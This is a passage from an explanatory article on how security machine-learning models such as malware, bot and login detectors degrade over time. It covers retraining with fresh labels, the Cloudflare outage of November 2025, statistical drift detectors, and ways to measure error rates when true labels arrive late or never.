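| Windows, decision trees | September 2019 | 0.975 | 0.91 after a year |

The starting scores are not strictly comparable, because the first two come from shuffled tests. The LightGBM figure is also slightly inflated. Haque and colleagues measured it on data held back from December 2013 and December 2014, so the detector had already trained on most of 2014 when they tested it on December 2013.

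The breakdown of errors in LAMDA matters more for monitoring than F1 does. LightGBM missed under 2% of malware at the start, 51% in 2016–17 and 64% in 2018–25. Over the same periods, its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.9% and then 1.3%. Haque and colleagues think the rate fell because harmless apps behave more consistently over the years. A detector can therefore come to miss most malware while its users complain less than before.

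The decline was also uneven. Performance fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered in 2019–22 without any retraining, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. Scores varied so much that the averages in the table are a poor guide to any single year. There is no standard rate of decay, even for Android malware. On an older collection called API Graph, the same type of detector fell from 0.86 to 0.67 within two years of its training data and then stayed at about 0.68 for the next four.

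Windows detectors seem to last longer, but they can still get worse quickly after months of steady results. *Trident*'s static detector, which judges programs without running them, was trained on files up to September 2019. Combining its miss rates for known and new malware families in the data behind the paper gives an overall miss rate of between 2% and about 5% in every month through June 2020, then 10% in July, 15% in August and 17% in September. A company that had checked the detector for the first nine months would have had little reason to expect the rise.

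The jump came mainly from malware families the detector had trained on, which had changed enough for it to miss more of them. It missed 15% of the malware from these families in September 2020, up from less than 5% in June, and they accounted for about three quarters of all its misses in September. New families made up 15% of that month's malware, and the detector missed 27% of that malware. Earlier work that Kalný and colleagues summarise found no significant drift within families, but it examined only a few.

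*Trident* also tested detection rules that a language model wrote from records of what each program did when it ran. With the language model helping in doubtful cases, these rules missed 3% to 7% of malware from known families throughout the year. That fits the idea that attackers can disguise a file more easily than they can change what it has to do. The language model might have seen the 2019–20 malware during its own training, so the researchers repeated the test with malware from 2026 and caught 94% of it. This answers the concern about memorisation, but the training and test files both came from 2026, so it doesn't show that the rules would keep working for another year.

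Real deployments may well be harder than the Android experiments, which leave out the apps that a detector would find most difficult. The three Android collections count an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flag it and as harmless if none do. They exclude apps flagged by one to three engines, which made up about 9% of the source archive when Kan and colleagues used it.

### How much retraining recovers

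A small number of fresh labels each month can recover much of the loss. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on Android apps from 2014–18 and 2021–23, using the first year of each period for training. Each month after that, some detectors were retrained with the correct labels for the apps they had classified with the least confidence. The table gives the area-under-time scores for the best conventional detector, using the same app features as Drebin.

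| Labels per month | 2014–18 | 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

On the older data, labeling 50 apps a month, about 1% of the total, produced more than half of the improvement that labeling 400 did. Many security teams could label 400. McFadden and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can review 80 samples a day by hand, so 400 would take five days' work a month.

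The paper's own detector, trained by reinforcement learning (rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones), did better than the conventional ones in most settings. Without fresh labels, it scored 0.58 on the older data, against 0.53 for the conventional detector. With 400 fresh labels a month, it scored 0.73, while the conventional detector scored 0.82. A company with a steady supply of labels may gain more from using them than from buying a more advanced model. McFadden and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences in these figures mean little. They also let detectors pass doubtful cases to people, which improved the scores further.

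*Trident* found a smaller gain on Windows files, where performance had declined less. Monthly retraining with 1% of the previous month's files, correctly labelled, cut the average miss rate over the year from 6.4% to 4.2% and slightly reduced the false positive rate.

Retraining every month regardless of need can waste effort. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (August 2026) compared three policies on 23,190 Android malware files dated 2005 to 2020: never retrain, retrain on every batch of 50 files, or retrain only when an automatic check finds that the files have changed. A neural network classified 82.5% of files correctly without retraining and 96.7% when retrained on every batch. When retrained only after a check found a change, it classified 93.8% to 94.9% correctly, depending on which of three checks was used. This recovered 80% to 87%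 of the accuracy lost without retraining, with 58% to 69% fewer retrainings than the every-batch policy.

Those figures are probably too optimistic for a security team. The models sorted malware into families, which is a different task from separating malware from harmless apps. The researchers also tuned the models on the test data, and say the results are best read as an upper bound. Each new model was trained on correctly labelled files only slightly older than those it was tested on, whereas a company whose labels arrive six weeks late could only retrain on malware that was at least six weeks old.

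More labels don't help much if the model's inputs leave out whatever has changed. When McFadden and colleagues described the 2021–23 apps with a compact set of 379 traits, 400 labels a month raised their own detector's score only from 0.44 to 0.51. In a related 2023 result, Kalný and colleagues found that retraining with newly chosen traits improved F1 by 22% on one Android collection and 9% on another, compared with retraining alone. When retraining stops working, engineers should check the inputs before collecting more labels.

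### Do the findings carry over to logins, payments and network traffic?

Other kinds of security models probably also get worse after deployment, but the speed may differ. Kan and colleagues found less pronounced drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. None of these experiments measured network intrusion, payment fraud or logins, so they give no basis for saying that a fraud model loses a certain number of points a year.

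Fraud and login models could well decay faster than malware models. Someone testing stolen cards learns within seconds whether a payment went through, and can try another approach at once. Legitimate activity is also likely to be less stable. Harmless apps may behave consistently from year to year, but companies merge, open offices and change suppliers, so an operator should not count on the steady false positive rates in LAMDA.

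Nor would those rates be acceptable for the login model, since even LightGBM's lowest average, 1.3%, would mean about 1,300 wrong suspensions a day.

The company can estimate how fast its own model decays by running the time-ordered test on its old logins. It would train a copy of the model on the first six months of last year, then score it on each later month without retraining it. If the copy's detection rate fell from 90% to the company's limit of 80% by the fifth month, waiting half a year to retrain would be too long. The test would still somewhat overstate the detection rate, because the company's records contain only the attacks that somebody discovered. A year with little decay also would not prove that the next year will be similar, as the Windows detector's first nine months suggest.

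### A broken pipeline: Cloudflare's outage

A pipeline fault can degrade a model in minutes, while drift takes years. In Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, the duplicate rows in the bot model's feature file came from a query that looked up columns by table name without specifying the database. This was harmless while only one database was visible to the query. A permissions change then exposed the underlying tables in a second database, and the query returned their columns too, more than doubling the length of the file. Where the older proxy software was running, it gave every request a bot score of zero instead of crashing, and customers whose rules did not use the scores noticed nothing.

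Finding the cause took about two hours. Engineers began investigating at 11:32, but they first saw trouble in a storage service that depended on the proxy, and they spent time limiting traffic to it. The fault also came and went, because Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually and the query, which ran every five minutes, could run on either an updated part or an old one. By 13:05 the team had found a way to route two services around the problem, and by 13:37 it was confident that the bot model's file was the cause. Stopping the file from spreading took another 47 minutes, and some systems did not recover until 17:06.

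Customers normally switch off a bot-blocking rule in Cloudflare's dashboard, but the dashboard's login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had also failed. Most people who were not already logged in could not get in. A company that plans to override a vendor's model should make sure it can still do so when the vendor is down.

According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published after a second outage on 5 December, both outages involved configuration changes that reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare released new software first to its own staff and then to growing shares of customers, and could reverse a bad release automatically. Configuration changes, including those to the bot model's file, skipped these stages. Cloudflare wanted the speed because attackers change tactics quickly, but concluded that it rarely needed changes to spread almost instantly.

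By May 2026 Cloudflare had added several checks:

- Most internal configuration changes now spread in stages, with health monitoring and automatic rollback.
- Software that cannot read a new file keeps using the last good one.
- Engineering rules require services to check that the data they receive are in the expected state.
- Staff have backup ways into 18 key services, which more than 200 of them practised using in a drill in April.

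If there is no good file to return to, the bot model now "fails open", letting traffic through without a proper score. That suits a website that would rather admit some bots than block everyone. The login model's operator would face the same choice. During a three-hour failure at an average time of day, failing open would let in about 12 attackers, while failing closed would shut out about 12,500 legitimate users.

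Cloudflare says that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible for a file that makes software crash. A file that loads normally but contains wrong values is harder to catch, as is a fault like the one on the older proxy, which returned zeros instead of error pages. Each team at Cloudflare chooses how to judge whether a rollout has succeeded. If the bot team counts only errors and crashes, a model that wrongly scores every visitor as a bot could still pass.

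## How can drift be detected before the true answers are known?

Operators can detect drift before the true answers are known by comparing a model's current scores with earlier ones. If a bot filter suddenly scored every visitor as a bot, its operator could notice the change from the previous day's scores within minutes. The same comparison works for slower changes, but it doesn't show whether the model now makes more mistakes. Operators use it anyway because the true answers arrive late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait in fraud detection at 30 to 180 days.

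### What the operator can watch immediately

| Signal | What it could reveal in the login model | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input features, such as country or device | A new office abroad | Attackers who log in from the victim's own city |
| Missing values | A failed location lookup | A feed that is complete but wrong |
| Scores | A new mix of logins that the model rates as riskier | Attackers whose logins still get low scores |
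| Suspensions per day | A doubled false positive rate | Extra mistakes that offset missed attackers |
| The model's confidence | Logins unlike any in the training data | Confident mistakes |

Missing values are the easiest of these signals to monitor and probably the first to check, since a broken feed also distorts every other signal. Some tools estimate the model's error rate from its confidence, but the estimate fails when the model assigns high confidence to wrong answers.

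An operator with more resources can run a second model on the same logins and count how often the two disagree. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) rates this as one of the few label-free signals moderately able to catch concept drift. The method fails if both models go wrong in the same way, which is likely if they were trained on the same data.

Most methods for comparing old and new data follow the steps in *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*: choose two periods, summarise the data from each, measure the difference, and judge whether chance could explain it.

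### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is common in credit scoring and fraud detection. The operator divides the baseline scores into bands and records the share of cases in each. Later, the operator calculates the shares again using the same bands. If *e*<sub>i</sub> is the baseline share of band *i* and *a*<sub>i</sub> is its share now, then

PSI = Σ (*a*<sub>i</sub> − *e*<sub>i</sub>) · ln(*a*<sub>i</sub> / *e*<sub>i</sub>)

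The index is zero if no share has changed. Suppose the login model's scores fall into three bands:

| Score band | Baseline | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 85% | 0.0029 |
| Middle | 9% | 12% | 0.0086 |
| High | 1% | 3% | 0.0220 |

The total is about 0.03. The usual rule treats anything below 0.1 as stable and anything above 0.25 as a major shift. But the riskiest band has tripled, from 1,000 logins a day to 3,000. If the same share of that band crossed the decision threshold, suspensions would rise from 190 a day to 570.

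Chance can't explain the change, because with 100,000 logins on each side, random variation would produce an index of around 0.00004. The index is low because it gives little weight to changes that involve a small share of all cases, and security models act on a tiny share. If the operator used only two bands, suspended and not suspended, a tripling of suspensions would give an index of 0.004. Suspensions would have to reach about 3,500 a day before the index passed 0.1. The operator should therefore also track the number of suspensions.

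With small batches, by contrast, the index raises false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on income records that had not changed, with the alarm set at 0.2. With 50 records a day, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on about 12 days, and with 300 on none. This is roughly what one would expect, since a ten-band index on 50 cases averages about 0.18 by chance. The login model's operator would have this problem when checking only the 190 suspensions a day, for example to see which countries they come from.

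### Two-sample tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples without dividing them into bands. For every score, it finds the share of each sample at or below that score, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. The operator treats the gap as a sign of drift if chance alone would produce one that large less than, say, 5% of the time. At the 5% level, the gap must exceed about 1.36 · √(2/*n*) for two samples of *n* cases each.

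In the example, 90% of the old scores and 85% of the new ones fall in the low band, a gap of 5 percentage points. With 100,000 logins in each sample, the limit is 0.6 points, so this test would raise an alarm although the stability index did not, but with 200 in each, the limit is about 14 points and it would not raise an alarm.

With large samples, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test becomes sensitive to differences that don't matter. Solozobov cites a 2022 study of supply-chain models in which every test result was highly significant but no change mattered in practice. The test can still overlook a change in rare events. If suspensions tripled while all other scores stayed the same, the gap would be only 0.4 points, below the limit even with 100,000 logins a day. A daily count of suspensions would reveal the change at once, because chance alone moves it only between about 160 and 220.

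Testing many features separately also adds false alarms. An operator who tests 20 unrelated features every day at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a day.

### Comparing many features at once

Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features combine. For example, logins at 3 a.m. and logins from new devices could each stay as common as before while logins with both traits became ten times as common. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this change because it compares all the features together.

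It starts with a measure of similarity between two cases, *x* and *y*, usually

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / *σ*)

This is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones, with *σ* often set to the median distance between cases. The method then averages the similarity within the old batch, within the new batch, and between the two:

MMD² = average within old + average within new − 2 · average between old and new

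If both batches come from the same source, cases resemble those in the other batch as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero. To judge a larger value, the software mixes the batches, splits them at random and repeats the calculation, perhaps 100 times. If hardly any random split gives a value as large as the original, the operator concludes that the data have changed.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* compared three ways to decide when to retrain a malware classifier. One was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Another used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around typical files, and measured how many new files fell outside it. The third grouped files into clusters and measured how well the clusters separated. When the classifier was a neural network, the boundary method gave slightly more accurate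 results than clustering. MMD was the least accurate but needed the fewest retrainings.

The paper suggests that the boundary method may react mainly to changes that matter to a classifier. The choice of comparison may also have affected the results. MMD compared each batch only with the previous one, so it could miss gradual drift, whereas the boundary stayed fixed until it triggered an alarm.

MMD can also miss a change in a single feature. When Singh shifted only the ages in the income records, by up to 20 years, MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift.

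### Running sums and adaptive windows

A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up small deviations that look harmless one day at a time. Let *z*<sub>t</sub> be the difference between day *t*'s value and the baseline, measured in standard deviations. The running sum is

*g*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *g*<sub>t−1</sub> + *z*<sub>t</sub> − *δ*)

The allowance *δ* offsets ordinary variation, and the operator gets an alarm when *g* exceeds a limit *λ*. A second sum, with −*z*<sub>t</sub> in place of *z*<sub>t</sub>, detects decreases. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a study of radio networks, used *δ* = 0.3 and *λ* = 10. The table applies those settings to the login model's daily suspensions, which have a baseline of 190 and a standard deviation of about 14.

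| Change | Average suspensions per day | Typical day of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate doubles | 290 | 2nd |
| Detection rate falls to 60% | 160 | 6th |
| Suspensions rise by one a day | 191, 192, 193 and so on | 21st |

The chart is most useful when the detection rate falls, because six days in a row with about 160 suspensions are hard to explain by chance. The operator still has to find out whether the model is missing attackers or there are fewer attacks. Real login counts also fall at weekends, so the operator would need to compare Sundays with Sundays.

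A related method, Page-Hinkley, compares each value with the average of all values so far. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies it to network traffic. The method needs no fixed baseline, but slow drift also shifts the average, which makes the drift harder to detect.

Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) chooses its own periods to compare. It keeps a window of recent values and tries different ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it reports drift and discards the older part. While nothing changes, the window grows and smaller shifts become detectable. Following *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), the threshold is

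*ε* = √( ln(4|*W*| / *δ*) / 2*m* )

Here |*W*| is the number of values in the window, *δ* now controls how easily chance can cause an alarm, and *m* = 1/(1/*n*<sub>0</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>1</sub>), where the two parts of the window contain *n*<sub>0</sub> and *n*<sub>1</sub> values.

*The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) notes that the number of cases needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of the shift's size. Suppose the login model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.01. With *δ* = 0.002, ADWIN would need about 200,000 logins on each side of the cut, or two days before the change and two days after. A doubled false positive rate raises the share of suspended logins by only 0.001, which would take about 25 million logins on each side, or roughly eight months, to detect. Many software versions of ADWIN use a tighter threshold that accounts for how rare suspensions are,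 and operators should check whether theirs does before relying on it for rare events.

Researchers usually apply CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN to a model's errors, which requires labels, but these methods work on any series of numbers. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) notes that they can compare streams of input data without labels. The drift detection method (DDM) watches for a rising error rate, so it cannot detect drift until labels arrive, although *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* lists it among the unsupervised methods.

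### Conformal methods

Conformal methods measure how unusual a new case is compared with earlier ones. The operator chooses a measure of strangeness, such as the distance to the most similar known cases, and calculates it for a set of reference cases and for the new case. The conformal p-value is roughly the share of reference cases that are at least as strange as the new one. If 20 of 1,000 reference logins are at least as strange as a new login, the new login's p-value is about 0.02.

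Transcend applied this idea to malware in 2017. Kalný and colleagues explain that it calculates a separate p-value for each class. If a detector classifies a file as malware but the file looks unlike known malware, the p-value for the malware class is low, however confident the detector is. Transcendent improved the calibration in 2022.

Kalný and colleagues studied classifiers that tell pairs of malware families apart. They tested whether the share of files that Transcendent rejected tracked the change in a classifier's accuracy over the next two months. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect tracking. One version of Transcendent averaged 0.23 and reached 0.85 for one pair, while the other version averaged −0.08. The team's own best signal averaged 0.42, but it required labels because it compared classifiers retrained every two months.

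When the classifiers instead had to separate malware from harmless files, one of the team's signals had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another. Because the signal moves in opposite directions for the two families, an operator could not set one sensible alarm threshold for it.

Newer methods combine many p-values into a running bet called a conformal test martingale. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on them. A gambler might start with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bet that the next case will be unusually strange, with each p-value *p* multiplying the stake by 1.5 − *p*. If p-values stay around 0.1, the stake grows by a factor of about 1.4 each time and passes 100 on about the 14th bet. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake will reach 100 is at most 1%, however long monitoring goes on,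 whereas repeated ordinary tests would eventually produce a false alarm.

Ordinary martingales have trouble detecting slow changes. In simulations in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), they detected only sharp drift consistently and behaved similarly whether slow drift was harmful or not. A martingale's value can also shrink again as the changed data become typical.

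*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a weighted version of the conformal martingale that adapts to mild shifts. One martingale monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs. A second martingale then tests whether the model's predictions still fit after the reweighting. If only the first raises an alarm, the shift is probably harmless. If both do, the inputs have moved too far for the reweighting to work. An alarm from the second alone suggests concept drift.

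On three datasets with harmful concept drift, none of them from security, the weighted martingale raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 cases, while a method that tracked prediction failures directly took 537 to 803. But the second martingale needs the true answer for each case. Without those answers, the login model's operator could run only the first martingale, which cannot show whether a shift is harmful.

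### How often do detectors get it wrong?

Experiments on security data rarely report both false alarms and detection delays, so the most detailed comparisons use other kinds of data. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested ten detectors, which looked for drift in the errors of simple classifiers, on 16 datasets. The detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift. The table shows results for three of them on one artificial dataset with gradual drift.

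| Detector | Average cases between false alarms | Average cases until detection | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |

ADWIN detected drift fastest and missed the least, but at 100,000 logins a day it would raise about ten false alarms daily. The results also depended heavily on the classifier that supplied the errors. When Iovine and colleagues replaced it with a decision tree, DDM raised a false alarm about every 1,400 cases instead of every 238,000. A published ranking is therefore a poor substitute for testing a detector on the company's own data.

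*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared drift detectors on mostly artificial data. A detector that used only inputs raised no false alarms and detected input shifts after 1,000 cases, but it missed every change in the relationship between inputs and answers (concept drift). Page-Hinkley and ADWIN, which used the model's errors, had false alarm rates of 13% and 18%. Oda's own method made no mistakes on the artificial data, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Oda also designed the test. The method needs labels to detect concept drift, and when labels arrived 1,000 cases late, the alarm was delayed by the same amount.

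For network intrusion, *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes a detector that identifies individual traffic flows that have drifted. On two tests, its recall (the share of cases correctly identified, averaged over drifted and unchanged flows) was 84% and 82%. In a company network, 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows had drifted since the month before. Labelling only those flows would reduce the labelling work by 97%.

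But in the first test, average precision was only 50%. With recall that high, drifted flows were probably so rare that nearly all flagged flows were false alarms. The same base-rate problem makes more than half of the login model's suspensions wrong.

### Why a detected shift may be harmless

A model can keep working well on a new mix of cases. If a company hires 500 people in a city where it already has an office, the login model will receive more logins from that city, but it can already judge them. Prinster and colleagues created a similar situation with data on medical spending. After the mix of people changed, the model's predicted ranges still contained the true answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted version did not.

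Retraining a model in response to a harmless shift wastes labels. In Oda's experiment, retraining when only the inputs had changed used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. When the rules that determine the correct answers had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. The operator should therefore look for the cause of an alarm before retraining.

It helps to look at features and scores together. Solozobov trained a credit model on loans from 2008 and monitored it for ten years without updating it. In 2009 the stability index was already 0.51 for the features but only 0.01 for the scores, so the applicants had changed without much effect on the model's output. By 2012 all four monitors were above their thresholds, and they stayed there through 2018, so the alarms could not help an operator tell a bad year from an ordinary one.

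### Why harmful drift can leave the inputs unchanged

Any measure calculated only from inputs and scores cannot change if the inputs and the model stay the same, even if the right answers have changed. Solozobov illustrated this by reversing up to 25% of the loan outcomes without changing the applicants' data. None of the four monitors' readings changed, which was certain in advance because the experiment altered only the labels. The experiment therefore illustrates the logic but does not show how often such drift happens.

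Solozobov's payment data contain a more natural example. Fraud made up 2.5% of payments in the first month and about 3.8% over the following five months, yet the stability index for the input features stayed below 0.07. The rise would have changed a fraud model's precision and the number of frauds it missed, though it does not prove that the model would have become less accurate.

Harmful changes can also affect too little traffic to be detected. Attackers account for 0.1% of the login model's traffic. If all 100 of them switched to a new tool overnight, no feature's distribution could shift by more than 0.1 percentage points across all logins, well below the 0.6 points at which the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects a change. Checks on all logins therefore mostly detect changes among harmless users.

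The operator can improve the odds of detecting a change by running a separate check on the 1,000 highest-scoring logins each day. The 90 attackers whom the model catches make up 9% of that group, and the test's limit for samples of 1,000 is about 6 points, so the test could detect a complete change in their behaviour. The ten attackers who already get through would probably not be in the group. Attackers may also keep their activity looking normal, or change it slowly enough to avoid an alarm. The operator needs true answers for at least some of the logins that the model let through in order to find those attackers.

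## How can error rates be measured when the true answers come late or never?

The company that runs the login model can measure its false positive rate fairly well within a week, because locked-out users complain and staff can phone those who don't. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the company discovers some missed attackers only after weeks and others never. Random audits find very few of them, and planted attacks give a precise figure only for methods the company already knows.

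### Labels that arrive late

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud model, Manapat allowed 60 days for cardholders to dispute fraudulent payments. In the talk's example, Stripe launches a model on 31 December after testing it on payments from October, so the test data is two months old at launch.

Malware verdicts can take longer. Researchers often get them from VirusTotal, an online service that scans files with many antivirus products, whose verdicts can change. For *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of files for testing malware classifiers, researchers looked up each file within 24 hours of its first appearance and again at least 90 days later. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of how criminals deliver malware, waited three to four years because VirusTotal sometimes needs months or years to flag a malicious file. Even a verdict that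 has not changed for a long time can be wrong. *Maat* (2020) describes an app that its researchers had repackaged as malware themselves. Every scanner rated it harmless until July 2019, when one flagged it.

Late labels are still useful if the company compares counts taken equally long after the days they cover. Suppose it learns of three of each day's ten missed attackers within a week, six within a month and eight eventually. The detection rate for that day would appear to be 97% after a week and 94% after a month, although the model did not change. But if the model began to miss 40 attackers a day, the company would learn of about 12 within a week instead of three. This comparison works as long as people keep discovering attacks at the same speed.

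The harm from waiting for true answers, or labels, varies. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, notes that late labels leave users exposed to new threats for longer. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) compares automatic responses to drift. Faster labels improved the results on some data streams, but immediate labels made them much worse on a stream of insect-sensor readings. A company should probably test the benefit on its own records before paying for faster labels.

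### Labels that the model prevents

Some labels never arrive because the model acted. If Stripe blocks a payment, nobody will dispute it, so nobody finds out whether it was honest. This is one reason Stripe describes the false positive rate as harder to measure precisely than the fraud rate. Labels are also missing when analysts review only what the model flagged. If they checked all 190 of the login model's daily suspensions, they would learn that its precision is 47%, but they wouldn't find the ten attackers it let in.

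The gap in the data also distorts later models. In Manapat's example, engineers retrain the fraud model a year after launch with the same method and the same amount of data, and the new model does much worse. Manapat accepted that fraudsters adapt, but attributed the drop mainly to the first model, which had spent the year blocking payments and so removing them from the data. Neither model's error rate could be trusted without an estimate of what would have happened with no blocking.

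### Letting a few blocked cases through

To measure error rates, Stripe let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. Manapat explained the arithmetic with an invented example of a million payments, in which each payment scoring above the decision threshold of 50 had a 5% chance of being let through.

| Score | Payments | Outcomes known | Fraud among these | Estimated fraud in total |
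|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment represents 20 payments above the threshold, so 4,000 frauds among the released payments imply 80,000 above the threshold. The model's precision is therefore about 80%, and its detection rate is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Engineers also give each released payment a weight of 20 when they retrain the model.

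Releasing a flat 5% wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore released more payments just above the threshold, where the model was least sure, and very few near a score of 100. Each released payment counts as one divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five. The same records let engineers estimate how a different threshold or a new model would have performed, without a live trial. Manapat suggested setting a budget for the losses, for example $10,000 a month of fraud deliberately let through.

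The estimates are unstable when the chance of release is very small. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 payments with a score of 100, each one released counts as 10,000. Stripe's estimates over a rolling 90 days jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the period. The method also assumes that cases are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution was to release or block the whole checkout session.

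For the login model, releasing 5% of the 190 daily suspensions would let nine or ten through each day. After a week, the company would know the model's precision to within about 12 percentage points, but about 32 attackers would have got into accounts. That harm is hard to justify when the company can phone the owner of a suspended account and ask whether the login was theirs. Deliberate release makes more sense where the operator cannot reach the person affected or where a missed case does little harm.

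### Appeals, phone calls and the false positive rate

Counting successful appeals takes less work than labelling cases, and it sets a lower limit on the false positive rate. If 80 innocent people a day get their accounts back, the rate must be at least 0.08%. The number of suspensions sets an upper limit, because even if all 190 suspensions that day were wrong, the rate would be only 0.19%. The upper limit requires no labelling and is available the same day.

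Staff could narrow the range by phoning the owners of 20 accounts each day, chosen at random from the 110 whose suspensions went unchallenged. After a week and 140 calls, they would expect to find that about 18% of these owners were innocent, give or take 6 points, or 13 to 27 people a day. Adding the 80 who complained gives 93 to 107 wrong suspensions a day. Staff would have to check whom they were talking to, since an attacker who talks the help desk into reinstating an account also creates a false label.

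*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware detector trained on three months of files, with its threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. In two later months the actual rate was 0.35% and 0.62%. A common summary measure concealed this failure because the detector's ability to rank malware above harmless files had hardly changed. Counting suspensions would have exposed it, since at 0.62% the login model would suspend about 620 innocent users a day. With monthly retraining, the detector's false positive rate stayed below 0.2% in every month but one.

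### Auditing logins that the model allowed

Missed attacks are among the 99,810 logins that the model allows each day. A random audit of 1,000 of these logins a day would find about one missed attack every ten days. If it found only three in a month, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 29 a day, which means a detection rate between 76% and 98%. The audit could not provide a useful separate estimate for a small group, such as staff abroad. It would also take more than twelve times the 80 malware reviews a day that McFadden and colleagues cite as an average company's capacity.

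The company can find more attacks by auditing riskier logins more often. Suppose that each day, six of the ten missed attackers are among the 9,000 logins with middling scores and four are among the 90,000 with low scores. If staff audit 900 of the middling logins and 100 of the low ones each day, they find about six missed attacks in ten days instead of one. To estimate the total number missed, they count each attack found among the middling logins as 10 and each one found among the low-scoring logins as 900.

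Those weights cause the same problem as Stripe's. Suppose the true detection rate is 90% throughout. In most months, staff would find about 18 attacks with middling scores and none with low scores, so they would estimate six missed attackers a day and a detection rate of 94%. In about one month in eight, they would also find a low-scoring attack, and their estimates would jump to 36 missed attackers a day and a detection rate of 71%. The company should therefore report the two score bands separately and say that it knows little about the low one.

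Reviewers also have to recognise an attack, and a login with a stolen password can look entirely ordinary. Asking the account's owner is more reliable than studying the record, but people who are asked too often will start to click "yes, that was me" without reading the question.

### Planted attacks

Planted attacks avoid both obstacles because the company knows the true answer in advance. Testers log in to dummy accounts the way an attacker would, and the company counts how many logins the model stops. With 200 planted attacks a week, the company can measure a detection rate of 90% to within about 4 percentage points. If the rate fell to 60%, the model would catch about 120 attacks instead of 180, a drop too large to be chance.

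This testing takes much less work than auditing 1,000 logins a day, but testers need realistic devices, locations and network connections. The company must also keep the results out of its ordinary statistics and training data. Otherwise the 180 test suspensions a week would raise the model's apparent precision, and the next version might learn to recognise the testers.

The weakness of planted attacks is that they are ones testers already know about. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the malware detector caught 97% to 99% of malware from families it had trained on but only 70% to 96% from families it had never seen. Unseen families grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. A test using only known families would have missed most of the resulting decline in detection. The researchers did not plant attacks, so this is indirect evidence, but the login model could fail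 in the same way. If a quarter of real attackers switched to a new method that the model caught only 30% of the time, its detection rate would fall to 75%, below the company's limit of 80%, while it still caught 90% of the planted attacks.

Testers can reduce the problem by copying methods that late fraud reports and audits have revealed, and by inventing variations the model's engineers have not seen, though they will still tend to be behind the attackers.

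### Estimates from the model's own confidence

The confidence-based estimates mentioned earlier assume that the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the login model gives each login a probability of being hostile. If that probability averages 0.01% across the 99,810 allowed logins, about 10 of them should be attacks, so the company can estimate missed attackers immediately.

This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that one in 1,000 of the logins it rates at 0.1% is hostile. Because hostile logins are so rare, an average rating just 0.01 percentage points too high would double the estimate. Calibration is also likely to fail when attackers adopt new methods, which is when the company needs it. If 30 attackers who would have been caught switched to a method that the model rated as almost certainly harmless, suspensions of attackers would fall from 90 to 60, but the estimate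 of missed attackers would stay at about 10. The company would calculate a detection rate of 86% when the true rate was 60%.

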